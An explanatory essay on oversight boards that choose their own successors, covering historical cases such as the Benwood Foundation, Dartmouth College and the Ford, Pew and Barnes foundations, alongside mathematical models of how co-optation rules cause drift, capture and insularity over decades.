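# Oversight bodies that choose their own successors: drift and capture over decades

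## What is a self-perpetuating oversight body, and why would anyone create one?

A self-perpetuating body is a board, committee or trust whose members choose who fills its vacancies. Most nonprofit boards in the United States work this way, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, and so do many universities, endowed foundations and trusts that oversee companies. The arrangement keeps outsiders from changing a body's course by replacing its members, but it does much less to keep the members from changing course themselves. This matters a lot if the body is supposed to guard a purpose for decades.

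The Benwood Foundation, a charity in Chattanooga, Tennessee, is a small example whose history is unusually easy to follow because a dispute among its trustees reached the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation, Inc* (1979). George Thomas Hunter, who controlled three companies with valuable Coca-Cola bottling rights, set up the foundation in 1944 and left it his remaining shares in them when he died in 1950. Its board has three to five trustees, and when a seat falls empty, the remaining trustees vote to fill it. Hunter wanted two bankers to watch the companies for waste and inflated salaries, and two bottling executives, who knew what the shares were worth, to stop the bankers from selling them carelessly. Half the seats on this oversight body therefore belonged to people it oversaw.

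After Hunter's death, the four trustees worried that a death among them would upset the balance. In 1952 they signed a pact in which each named his own successor and the others promised to vote for him. They renewed it several times. In 1974 they agreed to sell the bottling shares, so the balance was no longer needed. Three of the four cancelled the pact in 1976 over the objection of the last original trustee, and after he died they enlarged the board to five. By then, three of the five had the name of an original trustee followed by "Jr." or "III". One trustee asked the court to confirm the new board, and it did. The judge held that trustees owe the charity their best judgment at the time a vacancy arises and cannot promise a seat years ahead.

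This board illustrates much of the subject's vocabulary. Co-optation means that existing members choose new ones, as when the three remaining trustees voted in two more in April 1977. The founding purpose is the aim written into a body's charter, deed or rule when it was set up; Benwood's was to support charitable, religious, scientific, literary and educational work in Chattanooga and elsewhere in the country. An enforcer is someone with the legal right to make the body keep to that purpose, such as an attorney general or a court. An outside appointer is a person or institution, separate from the body, that fills some or all of its seats.

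### Four ways to fill a seat

When a seat on an oversight body falls vacant, the sitting members can choose a successor, a wider membership can elect one, or an outside appointer can name one. An automatic rule can also give the seat to whoever holds a certain office or has the most seniority. Benwood's last pact, from 1972, used an outside appointer and an automatic rule as fallbacks if a named successor was unavailable. The bank's executive committee would nominate someone for a banker's seat, and a bottler's seat would go to the highest-ranking company officer not already on the board.

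A board may hold a "members' election" every year and still be choosing itself. CLEO's *Self-perpetuating boards*, a guide to the law in Ontario, calls a board self-perpetuating when all its directors are members of the organisation and nobody else is. The company that acts as trustee of the Wellcome Trust, the British medical research charity, had nine members in 2021, all of them its own governors, according to the accounts of the Wellcome Trust (2022).

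Whoever funds a body can also gain control of its appointments later, whatever the original charter provided. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty was a nonprofit broadcaster with a private board and government funding. A US government legal opinion, *Presidential Appointment of the Board of Directors of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* (1982), concluded that Congress could make further funding conditional on the President selecting that board, and that the Delaware courts would probably allow this. The Smithsonian Institution instead fills one position automatically, since its chancellor is always the Chief Justice of the United States. Time reported around 1930 that Charles Evans Hughes had held one of the seats for private citizens until his appointment as Chief Justice made him chancellor.

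Most real bodies mix these methods. Yale's board has ten "successor trustees" chosen by the sitting trustees and six alumni fellows elected by graduates, according to Yale Daily News. The university's president and the governor and lieutenant governor of Connecticut also have seats. The board is less open to outside influence than these formal selection methods suggest, because the two state officials take no part in its work and the alumni mostly vote on candidates picked by a nominating committee of their association, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *When alumni got the vote*.

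Dartmouth College's board was only partly self-perpetuating from the start. Its royal charter of 1769, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, named twelve trustees who would elect their own successors, but the governor of New Hampshire was a trustee by virtue of his office. Eight of the twelve had to be landholders living in the province and seven had to be laymen, so the trustees could not fill the board with ministers from Connecticut, who made up half of the first twelve. The founder, Eleazar Wheelock, could name the next president in his will, though the trustees could reject his choice.

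Outsiders can also have the power to veto new members without the power to appoint them. John D. Rockefeller accepted such a veto when he sought a federal charter for his foundation, as Abrahamson recounts in *Beyond Charity* (2013). A majority of nine office-holders, including the US President, the Chief Justice and the presidents of five universities, could have blocked any new trustee. Congress did not pass the bill. Rockefeller then went to the New York legislature, which did not ask for a veto, and the first board included eight members of his inner circle.

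### Why founders choose co-optation

The simplest motive is a founder's wish for like-minded people. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022), a guide for donors, quotes a foundation executive who advises choosing trustees whose "philosophical DNA matches yours, not necessarily their blood DNA". The founder is counting on these trustees to choose like-minded successors. Dartmouth's charter applied the same reasoning to the English gentlemen who held the school's donations, expecting them to appoint successors who would be "men of the same spirit".

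The other motive is to defend an institution against outside control. In the 1680s James II ordered the fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford, who elected their own president, to admit his nominee. They refused and elected someone else, so the king's commissioners broke down the doors, installed the nominee and expelled all but two of the fellows. Daniel Webster retold the episode in 1818, as Dartmouth's lawyer, in *Daniel Webster's Dartmouth College Case Argument before the Supreme Court*. He said that most members would not comply, so the king set out to turn the few who would into a majority.

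After the elections of 1816, a new party took over New Hampshire's government and passed a law putting Dartmouth College under overseers appointed by the governor, according to a teaching text from Oxford University Press. Daniel Webster, arguing for the college, told the Supreme Court that it was dangerous to subject colleges to the "rise and fall of popular parties, and the fluctuations of political opinions". He said donors would stop giving if they could not rely on their gifts being used as intended, and scholars would not build careers in such insecure posts. The court ruled for the college in 1819.

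Founders may also want to shut out owners. Nonprofit directors face no shareholder pressure because nonprofits have no shareholders (Dent 2014), and some founders have used this to put a company beyond the control of ordinary investors. When the drug manufacturer Henry Wellcome died in 1936, all the shares in his firm passed to five trustees, who had to spend the distributable profits on medical research (*The Wellcome Research Institution*). Recent variations on the idea include the OpenAI Foundation's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose special share lets it elect most of the AI company's directors.

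### What it costs

The same protection from outsiders also blocks people with good reasons to want a change, because nobody outside a self-perpetuating body can replace its members if it goes wrong. A reader of Nonprofit Issues asked whether it was legal that the directors of a tax-supported charity in their town kept voting for one another year after year, and it was.

Courts can still check a self-perpetuating board. Webster, arguing for Dartmouth, conceded that the state could use its courts to make trustees carry out the trust faithfully. But judges rule only on breaches of duty, and a board can be lazy, narrow or mistaken for a long time without committing one. Somebody also has to bring the case. The Benwood trustee sued under a provision open only to stockholders and members of the corporation. Benwood had no stockholders, and its only members were the trustees, so the people of Chattanooga,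 whom the money was meant to benefit, could not have used the provision.

England's old town governments show what may happen when a body chooses its own successors. Before 1835, many boroughs had a corporation, a council under royal charter, and in more than 180 of them only the corporation's members could vote. A royal commission investigated 285 towns. The extracts from its report on The Victorian Web, an online collection about the period, include an example of each of the main ways a self-perpetuating body can go wrong.

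Drift is a gradual move away from the founding purpose that no outsider causes. Many corporations elected members of Parliament as well as running their towns. The commissioners found that people in many places came to see the parliamentary vote as the corporation's only reason to exist, and in some boroughs it was the only function left. Politicians rewarded loyal corporations, so this drift had some outside encouragement. Capture occurs when the body serves the interests of those it oversees, or of its own members, instead of its purpose. At Cambridge, a council member openly defended using corporation property for the profit of individuals. Insularity is a narrow range of backgrounds and views among members, maintained by the way the body chooses them. Parliament had removed the legal bars on Catholics and Protestant Dissenters, who were often numerous and wealthy in these towns, but hardly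 any corporation had admitted any.

These problems do not have to occur together. The commissioners praised several corporations, including some that were strictly self-elected, and found that those without a parliamentary vote had generally governed best. Self-election seems to have done the most damage where a seat brought a valuable privilege that members wanted to keep to themselves. The commissioners' favourite contrast with the self-elected corporations was the common council of the City of London, whose members also seldom changed but faced a large electorate every year that could have removed them.

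The inquiry was a Whig project aimed at corporations mostly in Tory hands. Its secretary was the government's chief electoral fixer and ran it in a partisan way, according to the encyclopedia entry *Municipal Corporations Act*. The historical study *The End of the Urban Ancient Regime in England* describes the investigators as young liberal or radical lawyers, but still describes their borough reports as accurate. The named cases probably deserve more weight than the commission's verdict on the whole system.

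### Drift or sensible reinterpretation?

Not every change is drift, because a body that never adjusted to new circumstances would serve its purpose badly. Webster made this point with the English colleges, which Catholics had founded and which were educating Protestants well by his day. A reasonable test is whether the purpose stayed the same while the means changed, and whether some new fact called for the change. Benwood passes easily, because the even split between bankers and bottlers was meant to protect the shares and was no longer needed once the trustees had sold them.

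The colleges are a harder case than Webster let on, because judging them depends on how broadly one reads their founders' purpose. If it was education, the colleges adapted, but if it was Catholic education, they abandoned it almost completely. The Crown drove that change, so it was not drift in the strict sense. Founders often write their purposes very broadly. Benwood's certificate and Rockefeller's plan both refer to the "well-being of mankind", and almost any charitable grant fits those words, so drift from them is nearly impossible to prove.

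Wellcome's rules are tighter. Under the constitution of the Wellcome Trust (2011), the governors cannot alter the charity's objects, which centre on research in the biosciences and medicine. The amendments they can make need a two-thirds supermajority of the governors. If they change the rules for appointing governors without prior approval from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, they must report the change and apply to have the charity's governing scheme revised. Strict rules carry the opposite danger of lock-in, where values or rules can no longer be changed, whether they are good or bad. This is one reason some philosophers want to limit founders' power over later generations.

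### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a body's decisions with its charter. This requires records, which closed bodies often fail to provide. The English corporations commonly did business in secret, sometimes under oath, and the mayor of Durham refused to give even his own council the usual accounts. Members' backgrounds are easier to trace, and they reveal insularity directly. Of the eleven Rockefeller trustees in 1915, Abrahamson counts six who drew pay from Rockefeller or one of his foundations, and two more ran universities that had received large gifts from him. These ties show dependence on the founder, but they don't show that any particular grant was bad.

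Survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because a body can outlive its purpose. Relying on it also risks survivorship bias, judging a kind of institution only by those that lasted. Webster assured the court that colleges under the general laws had "always been found safe, as well as useful", but he was considering only colleges that still existed. Scandals and lawsuits bias the evidence the other way, because quiet, faithful boards rarely appear in the law reports. Benwood is well documented only because somebody sued. The 1835 inquiry comes closer to a fair sample because it covered both good and bad corporations, though it too could cover only those that still existed.

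Some research on "co-optation" uses the word in a different sense. The sociologist Philip Selznick used it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal regional development agency. He meant that an organisation absorbs outsiders who might threaten it, and so removes the threat. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring research on organisations as sites of struggle between interest groups. Both senses can apply to the same appointment. After hostile public hearings in 1915, Rockefeller's trustees elected the former US President William Howard Taft, having heard from a colleague that a larger board would help "to secure the confidence of the public". Taft resigned within months, worried that critics would attribute his political opinions to the connection.

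The oversight bodies most useful for studying succession differ in who chooses their members, and at least as much in who can hold them to their purpose.

| Kind of body | Who fills the seats | Who can enforce the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable foundation | Usually the sitting trustees | An attorney general or charity regulator, through the courts |
| Foundation that owns a company | Usually the sitting board, sometimes with seats for employees or the founder's family | A foundation or charity regulator, and the courts |
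| Religious order | Members admit newcomers and elect their superiors | Church authorities above the order |
| Cooperative | Members vote, often on candidates the board has put forward | Members, by vote or lawsuit, and sometimes a regulator |
| Central bank or high court | Usually the government or parliament; in some countries sitting judges choose new ones | The legislature, by changing the law |
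| International committee | Often the sitting members | Rarely anyone outside, though funders and host states can apply pressure |
| Body set over an AI developer | Mostly the sitting members | State attorneys general for a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation; for a trust such as Anthropic's, largely whoever its trust agreement names |

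## What do mathematical models predict when members choose their successors?

In mathematical models, requiring more members to agree on each newcomer sometimes keeps a self-perpetuating body close to its founders' views, but it can also fill the body with extremists or lead its majority to entrench itself. The outcome depends on whether the body is growing, what happens when members can't agree, and how far ahead they think.

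*Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) presents the simplest model. Each person's opinion is a point on a line from 0 to 1. For a charitable foundation, 0 might mean spending everything on local schools and 1 spending everything on medical research. Two candidates apply at a time, with opinions drawn at random from the whole line, and each member votes for the candidate whose opinion is nearer to their own. An admission rule, such as majority or unanimity, then determines who gets in, if anyone.

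### Groups that keep growing

Suppose first that the group admits people and never loses any. Under unanimity, a candidate gets in only if every member prefers them to the rival. If the members' opinions run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.6, the two ends of the group disagree and nobody gets in. The whole group agrees only when the point halfway between the candidates lies outside the members' range. With candidates at 0.05 and 0.15, for example, everyone is nearer to 0.15, so that person joins. This widens the range, so the next pair at that end must be even more extreme for everyone to agree. Newcomers soon come only from the two ends of the line, and after t rounds they typically lie within a distance of order 1/√t from an end.

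No member wants this outcome. It happens because the rule blocks every pair of candidates the members would disagree about, which includes nearly all pairs of moderates. A real board would probably reject both extremists and keep looking, but members in this model can only say which of the two they prefer.

Under majority rule, the candidate nearer to the median member, who has equal numbers on either side, wins. The median then moves towards the centre of the candidate pool, whatever the founders thought. For example, if two candidates are drawn at random from a pool spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the median is at 0.4, the winner is as likely to come from between 0 and 0.4 as from between 0.4 and 0.8, by symmetry. But 4% of the time both candidates are above 0.8, so the winner is too. In total, 52% of newcomers are above the median and 48% below, and the median gradually rises until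 it reaches 0.5.

The resulting group is more uniform than the pool it recruits from. The distribution of its members' opinions is a triangle that peaks at the centre, with three-quarters of the members coming from the middle half of the opinion line. Majority rule therefore replaces the founders' views with average outside opinion and admits few people with unusual views.

This takes an extremely long time, though. Alon and colleagues' approximation implies that a group of 500 with its median at 0.25 would have to grow to about 1,500 members before the median reached 0.3, and to roughly 220,000 before it reached 0.4. The founders' influence disappears as the group grows without limit, but in a group that never loses members, much of it could last for any period that matters in practice.

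A founder might try to prevent the drift with a veto. In the model, the founder is at 1, and a candidate can join only if the founder and at least a fraction r of the members prefer that candidate. If r is below one half, the group settles down with its most common opinion on the founder's side of the centre. If r is above one half, the group admits people closer and closer to 0, the opposite end from the founder.

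The case where r is two-thirds shows why. Members are ordered by opinion from 0 to 1. The founder's candidate needs the two-thirds of members nearest the founder, so the decisive voter is the member one-third of the way up from 0. At least half of all newcomers have opinions below this member's, but only a third of existing members do, so the one-third point keeps moving towards 0. The founder can reject the worse of two candidates but cannot make the members accept a good one, and the decisive voter sides with the founder only when the other candidate is even further from that voter's own opinion.

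Feldheim and Feldheim (2018), in *Convergence of the Quantile Admission Process with Veto Power*, extended this result to any pool of candidates. They proved that the group always settles down, and that how badly the veto fails depends on the pool. When opinions are spread evenly and the threshold is exactly one half, the end point is random, so two groups with identical rules and pools can finish in different places. The group moves to the far extreme only if the pool has plenty of candidates there. If most candidates are instead close to the founder and their numbers fall exponentially with distance, the veto helps a little at moderate thresholds. Their formula implies that with a two-thirds threshold, the average member ends up 0.83 times as far from the founder as the average candidate. With a nine-tenths threshold, the average member ends up 2.5 times as far away as the average candidate.

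Nobody has settled how intermediate thresholds affect a growing group without a veto. Alon and colleagues suspect that such a group moves to the extremes only if the threshold is above three-quarters.

### Boards with a fixed number of seats

Most oversight bodies have a fixed number of seats, so the model of a growing group fits them poorly. In Alon and colleagues' second model, which fits better, one member's term ends and the others choose between that person and a single challenger. An adversary picks both the member up for renewal and the challenger, so the results are limits on how far a board could ever move. Ordinary boards would usually move less.

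When a bare majority can elect a new member, there is no limit to how far the adversary can shift the board. Suppose five trustees hold opinions at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, on a line that now has no ends. When the term of the trustee at 1 expires, the adversary proposes someone at 6. The trustees at 4 and 5 prefer the newcomer to the incumbent, and in this model two votes out of four are enough. The board now stands at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with the same spacing as before, so the adversary can repeat the move indefinitely. After five votes, none of the original trustees is left. The adversary can do this to any board whose members all hold different opinions, by first making the spacing between them even.

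If the rule requires three votes out of four, the trustee at 3 has to agree as well. That trustee is only two steps from the colleague at 1, so they will accept nobody beyond 5. The challenger therefore has to come from within the existing range, and the board gets narrower. The limit holds in general because whenever the median moves, the members' total distance from the median falls by at least as much. That total is finite at the start, so the median eventually has to stop moving. Under the bare-majority rule, an evenly spaced board can move without reducing the total.

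The exact bound is as follows. Let the board have 2k + 1 members, let D be the distance between its two most extreme original members, and let the rule require ℓ votes more than half of the other members. Count the members from left to right. The one in place k − ℓ + 2 can never be further than Dk/(2ℓ − 1) to the right of the original range, and the mirror image holds for movement to the left. Some boards really can travel a distance of this order, so nobody could tighten the bound by more than a constant factor. For a board of nine it gives these limits on movement to the right:

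| Votes needed from the other eight | Member the limit applies to | Furthest distance beyond the original range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | No limit |
| 5 | Fifth from the left (the median) | 4 × D |
| 6 | Fourth from the left | 1.33 × D |
| 7 | Third from the left | 0.8 × D |
| 8 | Second from the left | 0.57 × D |

Requiring one extra vote limits drift that would otherwise be unlimited, but the limit is still wide, at four times the founders' whole range of opinion. Requiring a second extra vote provides most of the further protection. Under unanimity, no newcomer can be more than D outside the original range. Unanimity appears to have the opposite effect in a growing group. The results differ because one of the two options here is always a sitting member, so the board never has to choose between two extreme outsiders.

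A high enough threshold can also make a member impossible to vote out. On a board of 4k + 3 members, this requires a threshold of at least 3k + 3 votes, just over three-quarters of the board. On a board of eleven, that is nine votes. The protected member is a lone moderate between two distant camps of five. Neither camp can remove the moderate alone, so the danger is that a camp gradually drifts towards the centre. When a seat in the left camp comes up, the right camp and the moderate can supply six votes, so a nine-vote rule requires three more from the left camp's other four members. This is the three-out-of-four rule from the previous example, and it limits how far the camp can move. An eight-vote rule requires only two of the four, which lets the camp move all the way to the moderate.

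### Drift by chance: an illustration

A board can lose its range of views even if nobody on it is trying to exclude anyone. In a hypothetical board of N members, each member holds one of two views. Members leave at random, and the board replaces each one with someone who shares the view of a randomly chosen remaining member.

Let p be the share of members who hold one of the two views. The board's diversity is measured by 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the board is evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees. If i members hold one view and N − i the other, the chance that the leaver and the member the successor is modeled on disagree is 2i(N − i)/(N(N − 1)). When they do, i rises or falls by one with equal probability, and i(N − i) falls by one on average. Each replacement therefore multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 2/(N(N − 1)).

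On a board of five, each replacement multiplies diversity by 0.9, so diversity halves after about 7 replacements. On a board of nine, the factor is 0.972, and halving takes about 25 replacements. If members serve ten years on average, diversity halves in about 13 years on the smaller board and 27 on the larger one. Eventually all members hold the same view, and which view remains depends on chance. A view's chance of being the one that remains equals its share at the start, so a view held by three of five founders has a 40% chance of vanishing from the board.

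The split would never change if each newcomer shared the view of the member they replaced. Benwood's succession pact was meant to ensure this.

If a vacancy goes to a typical outsider with probability m, each replacement multiplies the expected gap between the board and outside opinion by 1 − m/N, where N is the number of board members. On a board of five that fills one vacancy in five this way, the expected gap halves after about 17 replacements. If all five founders held a view that only 20% of outsiders share, the expected share of the board holding it would by then have fallen to 60%. In this example, the board's insularity and the founders' distinctive views are the same gap, so outside appointments reduce both.

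### When members think ahead

In the models described so far, members don't consider how a newcomer will vote later. Economists have also studied models in which members do, and those members sometimes vote against their friends.

*Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 2001) models a group in which any single member can admit as many candidates as they like. A member may still delay admitting a friend, because the friend would bring in friends of their own, and may even vote for an enemy. In one example, a founder has five friends, each of whom has one friend the founder dislikes. These five disliked candidates, the second circle, all like D, who likes only E. There are four rounds of voting.

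If the founder admits his five friends at once, they bring in the second circle in the next round. The friends dislike D, but they know that the second circle will keep D out until the last round, fearing that D would bring in E. So the founder admits E at the start. The second circle then has no reason to delay admitting D, so the five friends keep the second circle out until the last round. If the founder scores +1 per round for each friend and −1 for each enemy, admitting E raises his total from about 4 to about 11.

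The example is contrived, because all the members know one another's preferences, nobody ever leaves, and everyone knows when the last round will be, whereas most charities have no last round. It still shows that a vote for a candidate is weak evidence that the voter agrees with that candidate. Barberà and colleagues also describe three founders who all rush to bring in their friends because they expect the others to do the same, although all three would have been better off waiting.

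Members may also care about the benefits of holding a seat. In *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, Cai, Feng and Weng (2018) modeled a three-member body in which one member retires each period and whichever of two types is in the majority shares the spoils. They found that unanimity produces better long-term results than majority rule, and that a body with some internal division does better than a harmonious one. An earlier working paper by Cai and Feng, with the same title, explains how this can happen. Members who will leave soon don't search hard enough for good colleagues, since their successors get most of the benefit, and requiring both types to agree on a candidate raises the standard for new members.

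If the spoils are large, a majority of two refuses every candidate of the other type, however good, and keeps control permanently, much like the worst of the self-elected English boroughs. Requiring unanimity doesn't necessarily help, because the two sides can veto each other's candidates for a long time. The working paper ranked majority rule higher than unanimity when politics is this intense, an exception that the published summary does not mention. The ranking is based only on the members' average quality, so a board of brilliant people who had abandoned the founding purpose would still score well.

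*Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) presents the newest model of this kind, which separates talent from group loyalty. Members belong to one of two groups and like having colleagues from their own, but they value talent more. A forward-looking majority therefore hires the best candidate almost every time. But when it leads by a single vote and another minority hire could cost it control of all later appointments, it takes a weaker candidate from its own side if its members don't value talent much more than group loyalty. A body could therefore look open for years and still reject a stronger minority candidate when control is at stake.

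Moisson and Tirole cite a 2017 study of Italian and Spanish scientific committees by Bagues and colleagues, which found that male evaluators became less favourable to women once a woman joined the committee. This is consistent with a fear of losing control, but it could have other causes. Most of the evidence Moisson and Tirole cite is about voters and academic hiring, and little of it is about oversight boards.

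Long terms make this worse, because members who expect to stay for years have more to gain from controlling future appointments. In the random-copying example, by contrast, long terms only slow everything down. An outsider who occasionally overrules the board can also make things worse. The majority becomes less sure of keeping control, so it builds a buffer of extra seats in advance and discriminates more while doing so. Rewarding the organisation for the quality of its members avoids this reaction.

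A supermajority rule can have the same effect. Moisson and Tirole consider a rule under which an uninformed outsider picks between the two candidates at random if neither gets enough votes. A majority short of the threshold could then lose control by chance. If members value talent only slightly more than group loyalty, the majority keeps favouring its own side until it is safely above the threshold. In Alon and colleagues' fixed-size model, by contrast, a higher threshold limits drift, because the sitting member stays when the challenger falls short. The effect of a supermajority rule may therefore depend as much on what happens after a failed vote as on the size of the threshold.

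In a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, which Moisson and Tirole summarise, a ruling group may refuse a reform that would benefit it now because the people it empowers could later take over. Moisson and Tirole also describe a 2015 model by Roberts, in which each new cohort is keener on expansion than the last, so members who agree to one enlargement may find that the newcomers vote for further ones the existing members never wanted. Benwood's enlargement from four trustees to five was the kind of step these models concern, though nothing in the court's account suggests that it led to further enlargements.

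### How well the assumptions fit a real board

The most damaging simplification is placing everyone on a single line of opinion. Trustees differ in expertise, background, temperament and commitment to the purpose, and these traits need not go together. In the random-copying example, outside appointments erode the founding purpose only because a single view represents both the purpose and everything else that sets the founders apart. An appointer who looked for people with unfamiliar backgrounds and a strong commitment to the purpose could reduce insularity with less drift. Feldheim and Feldheim list opinions with more than one dimension as an open problem, so it isn't clear which of the threshold results would still hold.

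All these models also hold each person's opinions fixed, so a body changes only when its membership does. But real trustees can change their minds. A trustee who spends fifteen years meeting a company's executives may come to see things their way, so a company could capture a board whose membership never changed. Newcomers may also learn the body's purpose from older colleagues, which would make the body more stable than the models predict.

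Sincere voting is a reasonable assumption for a board that rarely discusses its own future, but not for one split into factions. The strategic models overestimate how well members can plan, since they usually assume that members know one another's loyalties completely. When Moisson and Tirole let some members miss votes, so that the majority can no longer count on winning, the majority discriminates even when it has several seats to spare.

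Most of these models assume that the pool of candidates stays the same, and this assumption probably matters most for capture. Under majority rule, a growing group moves towards the centre of whatever pool it draws from. If public opinion shifts, the group follows slowly. If most candidates come from the organisation that the body oversees, the centre of the pool is that organisation's view, and the body will move towards it even if members vote for the candidates they like best and nobody pressures them.

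## Have charitable foundations kept to their founders' purposes?

Some foundations have kept to their founders' purposes and some haven't, but for many of the largest there is no clear answer, because the founder never wrote down a purpose specific enough to judge them against. The famous cases of supposed drift are also quite different from one another in how the board's actions compare with the founder's words.

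A perpetual foundation invests its endowment and gives away part of the return, so it can last indefinitely. Its trustees usually choose their own successors, as Benwood's did, though a founder can reserve seats for descendants or let an outsider appoint some trustees. The founder's deed or will limits what the trustees may fund. In the United States, tax law also requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, a rule that *Models of Philanthropy* (2025) traces to the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The rule keeps money going to charity, but a foundation can meet it by funding charities its founder would have opposed.

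Under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near", a judge can redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become impossible or impracticable to a purpose close to the original. A milder power, usually called deviation, lets a judge change the terms on which trustees run the charity but not its purpose. In both cases the trustees have to ask the court first and give their reasons in public. Trustees can also drift from the founder's purpose gradually without asking anyone, and the list of grants may be the only record that they did.

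### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936. Automotive History's *HFII resigns as Ford Foundation chairman* gives its stated purposes as "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Those words cover nearly everything a charity can lawfully do.

Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, signed away the family's control of the Ford Foundation in 1948. He and his brother Benson kept two votes on a board of sixteen, according to Capital Research Center's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018). Henry told a congressional committee in 1952 that it would hardly be right for one family to decide how to spend such large sums. He also appointed the committee that wrote the foundation's mission statement, known as the Gaither Report, and played a leading part in choosing its senior officers.

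By 1973 Henry Ford II had come to regret losing control of the Ford Foundation. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board", he told an interviewer (reprinted in Fleishman, 2018, *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*). He still thought the Gaither Report was good, and blamed himself for having been "so stupid as a young kid".

Henry Ford II, the last member of his family on the Ford Foundation's board, which by then had fourteen members, resigned in December 1976. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* describes his letter to the other trustees as an assortment of grievances. In it he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its professional staff seemed to have forgotten this. He also thought the foundation was spreading a much smaller income over as many problems as before, and that its staff were closing themselves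 off from outside ideas. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the staff discussed the letter widely without reaching consensus. Many said that if he felt so strongly, he should have stayed on the board and helped to change things.

Fleishman, a law professor, argues that a foundation can't depart from an intent that nobody ever expressed. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities, replied that Henry Ford's wishes were visible in his own giving. He gave away $37.6 million during his life, and the largest beneficiaries were the Detroit hospital that bears his name and a museum and a historical village in nearby Dearborn. When the hospital needed money in 1973, the Ford Foundation turned down Benson Ford three times and then Henry Ford II, because it didn't fund hospitals. After a trustee intervened, the foundation gave the hospital $100 million, but its president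 made clear that there would be no more.

The hospital story is the best evidence that the Ford Foundation had drifted, but the staff were resisting a family preference, not a written purpose. Henry Ford could have put the hospital in the charter, and his grandson Henry Ford II could have kept enough votes to protect it. A vague charter therefore explains this case better than drift does. Fleishman is less convincing about the letter's other complaint. He treats the disagreements between Henry Ford II and the staff as a sign of vigour, but a staff that ignores outside ideas is a problem even if it obeys the charter. In 2024 the foundation and the family published a joint account conceding that the quarrel had damaged the foundation's reputation and alienated some of the Fords. Henry Ford III had joined the board by then.

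### Founders who wrote more down

J. Howard Pew, who ran the Sun Oil Company, was much more specific about his purposes. Between 1948 and 1979 he and his siblings created seven trusts, known together as the Pew Charitable Trusts. Most had broad charitable purposes, but his own Freedom Trust, created in 1957, was meant to acquaint Americans with the "evils of bureaucracy" and the value of free markets and limited government. For some years after he died in 1971, the trusts continued to support conservative policy institutes. New managers changed the programme in the late 1980s, and by the 1990s Pew was a leading funder of environmental campaigns and of efforts to tighten the rules on political donations. Conservative writers objected to the change, which took place while members of the Pew family sat on the board.

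The Freedom Trust appears to have drifted from its founder's purpose. No court case or financial emergency forced the change, and tighter regulation is not an obvious way to serve the purpose set out in the 1957 text, however it is read. The other six trusts are closer to the Ford case, but critics tend to judge all seven by the Freedom Trust's deed because they shared a staff and a name.

Albert Barnes, a Pennsylvania drug manufacturer, left even tighter instructions. His foundation, chartered in 1922, was a school of art appreciation in the suburb of Merion, built around his collection of Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses. After his death the pictures had to stay where he had hung them, and the trustees could not lend or sell any. He also avoided a purely self-perpetuating board by giving Lincoln University, a historically Black university nearby, the eventual right to nominate four of the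 five trustees.

Barnes died in 1951, and half a century later the foundation had nearly run out of money. Three other charities, one of them Pew, offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved to central Philadelphia and the board grew. In 2002 the trustees asked a court for permission to do both. Lincoln objected at first but then settled for five nominees on a board of fifteen, so its outside appointees went from a large majority of the board to a minority. Some of the foundation's students continued to object. Judge Stanley Ott approved the plan in December 2004 but criticised the state attorney general's office for backing the trustees instead of testing their case. The new building opened in 2012, with galleries that reproduce Barnes's arrangement of the pictures.

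The trustees could fairly call the move a reinterpretation, since they kept the teaching purpose and the arrangement of the art, and the foundation was short of money. But Barnes had written the location into his terms because he cared about it, and the institutions that offered the rescue also wanted the move. Since outsiders set the conditions, this wasn't drift in the strict sense. The case also shows that an appointment rule can be easier to bargain away than a purpose. The court examined the move at length, but Lincoln University gave up its right to nominate most of the trustees in a settlement.

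In the Buck Trust case, the trustee tried to widen the area where the money could be spent and failed. Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left oil shares worth around $10 million to the San Francisco Foundation, which manages gifts from many donors. The money was for "the needy in Marin County" and other charitable purposes there. Shell bought the oil company, and the bequest grew to more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States. In 1984 the foundation asked a court to apply cy-près and let it spend part of the income in poorer parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, arguing that Buck could not have foreseen so large a fortune.

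Marin's officials and the state attorney general fought the request. After months of trial, the foundation gave up in 1986 and resigned as trustee. The court held that cy-près did not apply, because spending the money in Marin was still practicable even if it might do more good elsewhere. A new Marin Community Foundation took over the fund.

The San Francisco Foundation may have been right about where the need was, but Buck had named a place, so the departure from her terms was obvious. That place also had a government with lawyers and a strong interest in keeping the money. No government had a similar interest in defending Ford's purpose of "public welfare."

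### Do foundations move left?

The best-known general claim about the direction of drift comes from a magazine column, *O'Sullivan's First Law* (1989), where O'Sullivan wrote that all organisations "that are not actually right-wing will over time become left-wing". People often credit this to the historian Robert Conquest. O'Sullivan did quote a law of Conquest's in the same column, but it is a different joke, that the best way to predict an organisation's behaviour is to assume that a secret cabal of its enemies controls it.

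O'Sullivan, whose examples were the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and the Episcopal Church, reasoned that the people who take jobs in such bodies tend to dislike business and private profit. He argued that the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" then applies, under which permanent officials gradually bend an organisation towards their own interests.

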